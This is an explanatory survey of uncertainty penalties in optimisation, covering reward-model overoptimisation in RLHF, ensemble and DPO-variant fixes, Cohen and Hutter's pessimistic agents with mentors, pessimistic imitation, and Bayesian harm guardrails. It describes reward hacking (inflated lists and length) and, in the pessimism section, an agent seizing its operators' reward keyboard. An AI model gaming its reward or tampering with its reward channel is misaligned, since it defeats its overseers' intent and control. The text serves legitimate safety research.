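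Researchers disagree even about how to define the epistemic part. A popular definition is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, this formula gives 1 bit. For a coin whose bias could be anything, with every value equally likely, it gives 0.28 bits, although one seems to know less about that coin. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists among the measure's faults that it is not highest under complete ignorance.

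The result makes sense if the measure is meant to capture how much one more flip would teach. A flip settles everything about the first coin and little about the second, so the measure suits someone deciding what to try next. A pessimist needs a different quantity, which is how far the estimate could be from the truth. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" conflate several such ideas. It proposes starting from the decision and defining the reducible part of uncertainty as the expected fall in uncertainty from new data. On that view, a bonus and a penalty may need different versions of u(x) as well as opposite signs of β.

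### What a user can check

Khan and Šiljak suggest first checking whether the model can detect the quantity its uncertainty is supposed to cover. For slippery floors, one can remove the motion from the inputs, as they did, and see whether the predictions change. If they hardly change, the model's disagreement will not reveal a slippery floor.

Tests of u(x) should use options that the optimiser selected. A user can run the optimiser at several strengths, measure the true value of a sample of its choices each time, and divide each prediction error by u(x). If the errors are normal and u(x) is accurate, about 68% of these ratios lie between −1 and 1. If this share falls as the search gets stronger, that suggests the optimiser is finding errors that u(x) misses.

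*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines a direct measure of shared error for classifiers, *average wrong agreement*, which is the share of pairwise comparisons in which two models give the same wrong answer. Five models make ten pairs, so three test cases give 30 comparisons. If 12 of these are wrong agreements, the score is 0.4. Computing the score separately for random inputs and for inputs the optimiser chose would show whether selection makes shared errors more common.

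All of these tests except the first need an outside measurement of the truth. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in that measurement is indistinguishable from an error shared by every network. Two independent measurements make it possible to separate out the noise, because it is uncorrelated between them, but the amount of data required may be prohibitive. In their test on mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers gave a valid but uninformative bound, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000. So although a small sample can reveal that u(x) is bad, confirming that it is good takes far more data.

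A robot can also measure surprise, the difference between its prediction and what happens next. In the block-pushing experiment, surprise rose with every change listed in the table, including the slippery floor, which disagreement did not detect. But surprise can be measured only after the robot has acted, so it cannot prevent an irreversible first action.

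## Penalising uncertain rewards in language-model training

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a language model learns to write answers that a reward model scores highly. This is a large search over a learned objective, because a language model can write far more answers than people have rated.

### From comparisons to rewards

Raters usually compare two answers instead of scoring each one. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and its training assumes that

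P(raters prefer y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under this assumption, the *Bradley–Terry model*, raters prefer an answer that scores 1 point higher 73% of the time and one that scores 3 points higher 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Two reward models can therefore predict the same preferences even if one scores every answer 10 points higher, so anyone who combines several models has to remove such offsets first.

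The language model then learns, often by an algorithm called *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), to maximise

average reward − c KL(π‖π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and the KL divergence is the average of ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the answers π writes. The best policy for this objective is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/c).

With c = 0.5, a 2-point lead in reward multiplies one answer's odds against another by e⁴, or about 55. Like other distance penalties, the KL term does not depend on how uncertain the reward model is about the answers.

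### How researchers first measured overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more ratings than they could buy from people. They replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. Then they optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

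The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers, and returns to its starting level at d = 4, or about 24 million answers.

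Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study found no explicit law for the number of comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

Gao and colleagues also show that simple noise cannot explain the fall. If every answer's error came from the same normal distribution, independently of its true value, a higher reward would always mean a higher gold score on average, though the increase in gold score would be smaller than the increase in reward, as in the shrinkage formula. The fall requires other kinds of error, such as larger errors on unusual answers. An uncertainty penalty is meant to catch these errors.

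### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and tried three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The rules can disagree, as in this example with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
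| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | **3.0** | **3.0** |
| B | 9, 2, 2, 2, 2 | **3.4** | 2.0 | −0.5 |

The experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Human raters often disagree, so in one version Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels. The five reward models were trained on the same data and differed only in its order and in the random starting values of the last layer.

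In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimisation, but the two pessimistic rules prevented it. Under PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, but Coste and colleagues had to add a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

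Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five separately pretrained models. The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but two from different pretraining runs gave their top score to different answers out of 16 more than half the time.

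Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries chosen by these ensembles beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single models. Penalising disagreement added little, however, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. These results probably differ from those of Coste and colleagues partly because Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64 answers, and a larger search needs a larger penalty.

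Reinforcement learning then exposed errors that all the models shared:

- In a dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data.
- In a summarising task, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers.

Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so disagreement between members did not reveal the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that maximises the members' average reward, including any bias they share. Evaluating against a gold model can hide this problem, because any bias it shares with the smaller models is treated as correct.

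### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single expression. They replace the score of an answer by a probability distribution over its possible rewards, and then ask which single number to put into the KL-penalised objective. Their pessimistic answer is

−c ln E[exp(−r/c)].

This is the formula for Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, applied to rewards. It approaches the mean reward as c grows and the lowest possible reward as c shrinks to zero. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2c), which is the third rule of Coste and colleagues.

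For answer B in the table, the expression gives 2.2 at c = 1. The variance rule gives −0.5, lower than any of the five models' scores, because one model gave B a very high score. Hahami and colleagues warn about this flaw but still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because finer features of the distribution are even harder to estimate than the variance. With five models, the variance estimate itself has a relative error of about 71%.

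They also propose taking c from the KL penalty to avoid tuning λ, but acknowledge that the two quantities serve different purposes and need not be equal. At the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used with PPO, λ would be 50, whereas 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n tests. The paper proposing this choice reports no experiments that could show whether it works well.

Changing both signs gives an optimistic reward, c ln E[exp(r/c)], which is 7.4 for answer B. Hahami and colleagues derive it by Bayesian reasoning, assuming that an answer's probability of being "optimal" is proportional to exp(r/c). The optimism comes from that assumption, since a Bayesian who averages the reward gets 3.4, with no bonus.

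### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

Keeping several large reward models loaded takes a lot of memory. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the last-layer confidence width, which needs one reward model and one matrix computed in advance. In its experiments, the reward model and language model each had 7 billion parameters, and the gold model had 13 billion. As PPO continued, the width rose along with the gap between predicted and gold reward. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially for summaries.

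They also question the practice of penalising each answer separately. Suppose two answers have exactly opposite last-layer features, in a direction that the data do not cover. A last layer that overrates one must then underrate the other by the same amount. A language model that writes each answer half the time therefore has a well-known average reward, although each answer is uncertain. Their method, AdvPO, penalises uncertainty about the average, relative to a set of reference answers, and they prove that this is less conservative. People and GPT-4 together judged the results, given here as percentages of wins, ties and losses:

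| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties against plain PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| AdvPO against plain PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against separate penalties | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |

Even the separate penalties improved on PPO. On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO also got the reference answers, so those answers account for much of the lead. On dialogue, they made almost no difference to it.

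### Penalising unfamiliar answers in best-of-N sampling

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu and colleagues turn random network distillation from an exploration bonus into a penalty:

1. Let the language model answer the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations for these answers.
3. For each new answer, subtract the squared prediction error from the reward, after putting both on the same scale.
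4. Choose the answer with the highest result.

Yu and colleagues ran this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with up to 512 answers per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, followed by the percentage at N = 512:

| Test | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | **82.6, then 81.1** |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | **13.6, then 11.9** | 12.3, then 10.1 |
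| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | **22.9, then 22.1** | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty nearly stopped the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, which the small network had not trained on, ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. This shows that the reward model was harmful on those tests, but not that the penalty correctly targeted its particular errors. Familiarity may also partly reflect format. In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer did not present its result in the requested form.

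Accuracy depends heavily on what the small network learns to predict. When Yu and colleagues used the activations of a random network as the target, as the original exploration method does, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 74.9% at best, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's activations. Larger predictors halved the prediction error but made answer selection worse, because they could also predict the activations for unfamiliar answers.

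Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting with linear rewards, the penalised choice beats ordinary best-of-N by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(ln N). As N grows, the gap in value between the penalised choice and the best available answer becomes negligible relative to the best answer's value. They describe the conditions the proof requires as somewhat strong, so the theorem is a proof of concept.

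### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy can be rearranged to give

r(x, y) = c ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x.

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the last term, so the language model can learn from the comparisons directly, but overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

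*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the problem to the KL penalty. Suppose the starting model writes a certain bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the learned reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. With c = 0.1, the best KL-penalised policy writes the bad answer 69% of the time. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of π/π₀, so it can allow this ratio to reach e^(1/c), or about 22,000.

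Their alternative adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself. With both penalties at a weight of 0.1, the model writes the bad answer only 0.09% of the time. The justification is a bound on how far the learned reward can overrate a policy on average:

overestimate ≤ √(C(π) × mean squared error on the starting model's answers),

where C(π) is the average of π/π₀ over the answers π writes. For the KL-penalised policy in the example, C is about 4,700 and the mean squared error is 0.0001. The bound is therefore 0.69, exactly the amount by which the learned reward overrates the policy. Its KL divergence is only 5.7, no more than that of choosing the best of about 800 answers.

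In DPO, the change takes one line, replacing ln z with z + ln z, where z = π/π₀. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting method, χPO, competes with any policy that the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee requires data that cover every policy. The proof assumes that the starting model wrote the answers in the dataset. The ideal penalty weight also depends on how well the data cover the best policy, which nobody knows in advance.

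### Pessimism in direct preference optimisation

One could instead subtract an uncertainty estimate from the reward before deriving the DPO loss. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that only the difference between the two answers' uncertainties then appears in the loss, so the penalty vanishes if both are equally uncertain. Houliston, Pace and colleagues therefore multiply each reward by exp(−u/τ), where u is the uncertainty and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This factor pulls rewards towards zero, so it lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one. They report that GPT-2 Medium, a small model, gives better answers when trained this way than with plain DPO.

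Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use an ensemble of language models. Their method, PEPO, works as follows:

1. Split the comparisons into L equal parts.
2. Train a version of the language model on each part, with a DPO loss that learns slightly smaller differences in reward. The versions share most of their weights.
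3. Give each answer the lowest probability that any version assigns to it, after a correction for offsets, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
4. To sample an answer, draw one from any version and accept it with a probability equal to that lowest value divided by the version's own. Otherwise draw again.

For example, one version might write answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another with 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The lower probability for each answer is then 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. After these are rescaled to sum to 1, the model writes B 60% of the time, although neither version gave it the highest probability. About half of all draws fail, and more fail when the versions disagree more.

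Barla and colleagues prove that, with a finite list of prompts and answers, PEPO's regret depends on how well the data cover a single good policy. Unlike χPO, PEPO can be used without knowing which model wrote the answers. The theorem requires the number of versions, L, to be at least 3.5 ln(prompts × answers²/δ). With 1,000 prompts, 100 possible answers each and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is 67 versions. In practice two or three versions worked best, and for two of the models, using more gave worse results because each version had less data.

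They trained language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many different language models. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At each method's best point, the win rates were:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with added imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
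| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The comparison favours PEPO because the starting model did not write the answers, so the guarantee for χPO does not apply. These runs also took the lowest probability word by word, a faster approximation that the theorem does not cover.

### Optimism when raters can judge new answers

Raters may never see an underrated answer, even when they judge new answers during training, because the language model rarely writes it. Many online methods rely on the randomness of the model's sampling to find such answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls this passive exploration.

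Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, built one method for both situations. It picks the reward function r that minimises

(misfit to the comparisons) − s α V(r),

where V(r) is the highest value of the KL-penalised objective that a language model could reach if r were right, and α sets the strength. The sign s is +1 online and −1 offline. Suppose two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, and the best achievable value is 5 under one and 3 under the other. The optimist adopts the first and has raters check the answers it favours. The pessimist adopts the second.

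This approach does not calculate an uncertainty for each answer. When Cen and colleagues rewrite it as a DPO loss, the extra term pushes the language model away from a fixed reference policy in online training and towards it in offline training. The pessimistic, offline version is therefore another penalty on distance from the reference policy. In simulations with ten possible answers, the optimistic version performed slightly worse during the first 100 rounds but better in the long run.

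*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a similar bonus to online DPO and reports that it matched other exploration methods with significantly less preference data. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains that such bonuses deliberately overestimate uncertain rewards. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises the earlier bonuses for depending on what the current model would write, when training relies mostly on stored comparisons. Its bonus favours kinds of answer that appear rarely in those comparisons, and it improved on strong online methods across several benchmarks.

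Huang and colleagues note that the optimistic method has a guarantee for general classes of language model, but the guarantee for its pessimistic counterpart needs a convexity condition that real language models do not meet. Barla and colleagues use a pessimistic ensemble and leave open whether an optimistic one would explore better than existing bonuses.

A developer can reward uncertainty at one stage and penalise it at another. A model trained with the bonus could write answers for paid raters to compare, and one trained with the penalty could serve the public, where an overrated answer would harm users before anyone corrected it. More ratings correct a reward model only if the raters notice its errors. If the reward model overrates long answers padded with lists and the raters prefer them too, the new comparisons will reinforce the error.

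### Whether an uncertainty penalty adds anything to the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues got better results by combining a KL penalty with a penalty on disagreement between reward models. A KL weight of 0.01 was then enough to prevent overoptimisation, whereas with a single reward model they needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. Eisenstein and colleagues also got more reward at the same KL divergence by using ensembles, but that gain came mostly from averaging, since their plain mean did about as well as the pessimistic rules.

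*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) makes the strongest theoretical case against a separate uncertainty term. It proves that with a KL penalty, optimising the estimated reward directly gives regret that grows as ln T over T online rounds. Offline, the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε. Both rates match earlier results for optimistic and pessimistic methods, and in the paper's experiments the greedy method did about as well as those methods.

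The regret in these theorems includes the KL penalty, so staying near the starting model is part of the goal. This suits a developer who values the starting model's behaviour for its own sake. The theorems are less reassuring when the KL weight is small, because the best policy can then make an overrated answer thousands of times more likely. Liu's large losses for offline learners without an uncertainty penalty also arose when departures from the reference policy were only lightly penalised.

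Chi-squared penalties stop rare answers from dominating, but they treat equally rare answers alike. Yu and colleagues consider a chi-squared version of best-of-N too conservative because it also penalises unusual answers that are better.

Some reward hacks incur little penalty under any of these methods. Suppose the starting model writes lists in 8% of its answers, the rate in the preference data of Eisenstein and colleagues, and training raises this to 50%. If nothing else about the answers changes, the KL divergence is only 0.6. The penalty is then 0.006 points of reward at a weight of 0.01, and 0.12 at a weight of 0.2. The chi-squared measure C rises only from 1 to 3.4, because lists were already fairly common. Penalising disagreement between the reward models does not help either, because they all give lists higher scores.

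## Pessimism as a guarantee against unprecedented harm

Penalising disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that every model shares. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that avoids this problem in theory. Its set of models is so large that, for any new event of limited complexity, at least one model predicts disaster. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even one its designers never thought of.

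### How the agent decides

The agent acts in an environment that never resets, and it receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. A *world-model* predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. A *mentor*, such as a human operator, can choose an action when the agent asks. At each step the agent does the following:

1. Update a posterior over world-models and another over models of the mentor's behaviour.
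2. Keep the most probable world-models until their combined weight exceeds a chosen level p. An agent with p = 0.95 is "95% pessimistic".
3. Find each policy's lowest expected return under any of these models, and pick the policy for which this *pessimistic value* is highest.
4. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random from the posteriors, and calculate what that mentor would earn in that world. Ask the real mentor to act if the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise follow the chosen policy.

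The third step applies maxmin expected utility to a set of models that changes with the evidence. The fourth step makes the agent learn from the mentor as long as it may gain from doing so.

### A plant with three world-models

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and earns reward for output. It can run the pumps as usual, run them faster, or open a valve that nobody has ever opened. Opening the valve would raise output but also release gas over a nearby town, and the reward does not measure gas releases.

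Model A predicts the rewards correctly. Model B wrongly predicts that faster pumps will break down. Model C agrees with A, except that it predicts zero reward forever once the valve opens. The table gives the value of each policy, with the models' posterior weights at the top:

| Policy | A (60%) | B (30%) | C (10%) | Lowest of A and B | Lowest of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps as usual | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
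| Pumps faster | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Open the valve | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | **0.8** | 0.0 |

An 80% pessimistic agent keeps only A and B, and opens the valve. A neutral agent also opens the valve, because the valve's average value is 0.78. A 95% pessimistic agent keeps all three models and runs the pumps as usual.

Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would run the pumps faster. It has a 70% chance of drawing A or C. Under either, the mentor's policy is worth 0.7, which is 0.2 above the pessimistic value. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it has a 10% chance of being below 0.2, so the agent asks the mentor 7% of the time.

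The mentor's results eventually refute B, which leaves A with 86% of the weight and C with 14%. The 95% pessimistic agent now runs the pumps faster without asking but still leaves the valve shut. The 80% pessimistic agent keeps only A, so it would still open the valve.

### What the theorems promise

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy gets at least as much reward as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. Both results assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Neither result gives an upper bound on how long this takes.

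The safety theorem applies to any event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. It assumes that the agent's models include the true environment and every other environment that a program can simulate within similar limits. The agent then avoids being the first to cause the event with probability at least

1 − (1 − p)/w,

where w is the prior weight of the model that matches the truth until the event and predicts zero reward afterwards. In the plant this is model C, with w = 0.1. The formula guarantees a probability of only 50% at p = 0.95, but 99% at p = 0.999. If the mentor would never open the valve either, it probably stays shut for good.

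The proof has four steps:

1. Until the valve opens, A and C make the same predictions. No observation can therefore change their relative weights, and C stays one sixth as probable as A.
2. Bad luck can lower the true model's posterior weight, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. While the valve is shut, C's weight falls only in proportion.
3. The agent can drop C only if C's weight falls to 1 − p or below. At p = 0.999 this means a fall to a hundredth of its starting weight, which has a probability of at most 1%.
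4. While the agent keeps C, opening the valve has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent prefers any policy with a positive value, and asks the mentor if there is none.

The designers never have to define the disaster. They need only an upper limit on the computation required to recognise it.

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about tampering with rewards. Suppose operators type the agent's rewards on a keyboard. One model predicts reward from the operators' satisfaction, and another predicts it from the keys pressed. Both fit the data, so a neutral agent might gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models expects little reward from seizing it, because that would displease the operators and the first model would then predict low reward.

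### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on the mentor's behaviour. If the mentor opens the valve once and the plant still earns a positive reward, that refutes C, and the agent may then open the valve itself. The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events, so the agent avoids causing an unprecedented cure as much as an unprecedented accident.

The theorem is also limited to the action that immediately causes the event. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever its level of pessimism. An observer therefore eventually becomes 99% certain that the choices do not come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

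The safety theorem applies to this event too, so with a very pessimistic agent, the mentor almost certainly makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. The agent can therefore take most of the steps towards a new event, and the mentor can unintentionally take the last one. In a post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen notes that "taking an action that will eventually cause the disaster" is itself an event. But recognising that event may take more computation than the theorem allows.

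### Whether a safe agent would ever act alone

Guarding against more complex events requires more pessimism. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, and describing the event takes 20 bits. The model that predicts zero reward after the event then has about a millionth of the true model's prior weight. If the true model's prior weight is 10%, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − p to be about one in a billion.

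An agent that pessimistic also keeps many other models, including some in which ordinary actions end in disaster. Every moment is new in some simple sense. After 999 actions, for example, anything the agent does will be its thousandth action, which has never happened before. If the agent keeps a model that predicts zero reward from that action on, it has to ask the mentor. Such interruptions must eventually become rare, since the probability of asking tends to zero, but they could stay common for longer than the agent's useful life. Cohen acknowledges in the post that an agent pessimistic enough to make people confident of its safety may not be very useful.

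Cohen and Hutter reply that people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. A 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns and so outperform a human mentor. This is plausible, but an agent that ignores only one part in a billion of its posterior would have far fewer patterns to exploit.

Other researchers have tried to limit the use of mentors or do without them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) measures how much less likely an agent is than its mentor to avoid catastrophe over its lifetime. This is a demanding standard, because a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step leaves only a 37% chance over 1,000 steps. The total shortfall therefore has to shrink towards zero, whereas ordinary regret may keep growing as long as the average per step falls. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removes the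 mentor and lets the agent do nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar. This works only if doing nothing is safe, as it might be for a parked car but not for one on a motorway. Plaut's regret bound also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that describe a situation.

### Whether anyone can compute it

Cohen and Hutter suggest using the set of all world-models that a computer could in principle simulate, which makes it plausible that the true model is among them. But nobody can compute a posterior over that set. A set small enough to compute with may leave out the true model, and then none of the theorems apply. It may also leave out the models that predict disaster, as a small ensemble can.

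Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), tries to make the uncertainty estimates faster to compute. It introduces a Gaussian process kernel whose computing time grows as n log n with the number of data points n, instead of n³, so doubling the data slightly more than doubles the time instead of multiplying it by eight. The thesis reports better accuracy on regression benchmarks than a common faster approximation. But faster regression does not by itself produce a working pessimistic agent. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said it was "tricky" to build one with Gaussian processes and that something was not working.

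Cohen's post suggests another approximation, in which an adversary searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. The search would not have to list every model, but the guarantee would hold only if it never missed a model that mattered.

### Imitating the mentor instead

An agent that only imitates a person needs no model of the world, because it has to predict only what that person would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies pessimism to imitation. Its imitator keeps a set of probable models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

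PEPO, Barla and colleagues' language-model method, rescales these lowest probabilities so that they add up to 1. This imitator leaves them unscaled and asks for help with the remaining probability. If they add up to 0.5, for example, it asks for help half the time.

A number α determines which models count as probable. The imitator keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The imitator has a probability of at least 1 − α/w of never dropping the true demonstrator model, where w is that model's prior weight. It also asks for help less and less often.

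In a toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. There are 531,441 possible models of the travel agent, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client left.

The theory is far weaker than this result suggests. The theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and if all the models start with equal weight, the limit here is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to usefully constrain the number of requests in 32,768 steps. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that events which are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, but this bound is weak too. Once the bound is informative, squaring the demonstrator's tiny probability tightens it only about eightfold. They say the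 main weaknesses are that the true model must be in the set and that α is difficult to choose.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation more broadly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rejecting six published arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would pose a risk of human extinction.

### Why averaging over imitators is not enough

Pure imitation limits what an agent can achieve, so developers usually train a language model to pursue reward with a KL penalty that keeps it close to an imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this can fail when the imitator averages over a posterior.

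Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that, after some new event, people would follow a simple plan. An agent that waits for the event and then follows the plan has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however long it continues. More data about people's past behaviour may not help, because it does not show what they would do after an event that has never occurred.

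In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a total KL limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led to a string of empty replies. It used most of the limit in its first few turns, after which staying silent added little divergence. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better in 89% of comparisons. The experiment shows that simple behaviour can satisfy a KL limit even when it is unlike the original model's, but it doesn't show that the limit would permit a catastrophe.

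Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose measuring the KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator instead. If the true demonstrator model is in the set, the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action never exceeds the demonstrator's. A limit on KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrator. An action that the demonstrator would never take has a probability of 0 under the imitator, so no finite limit permits it. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation to this imitator, and they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible.

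### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a pessimistic guardrail, separate from the agent, that estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail selects theories of the world by the same α rule as the imitator and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

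Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the probability of harm under them is 1%, 5% and 60%, respectively. The weighted average is about 5%, so a neutral guardrail with a 10% threshold allows the action. At α = 0.1 the pessimistic guardrail excludes the third theory and also allows the action. At α = 0.01 it includes the third theory and blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues tested this on simulated slot machines that explode when a single reward is too high, so that reward and safety conflict. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked nearly everything and the agent earned little. In between, it did about as well as the neutral guardrail, sometimes with lower reward and more explosions. With 1,024 possible reward functions given equal prior weights, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below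 about 0.00005, where the guardrail seems too cautious to be useful.

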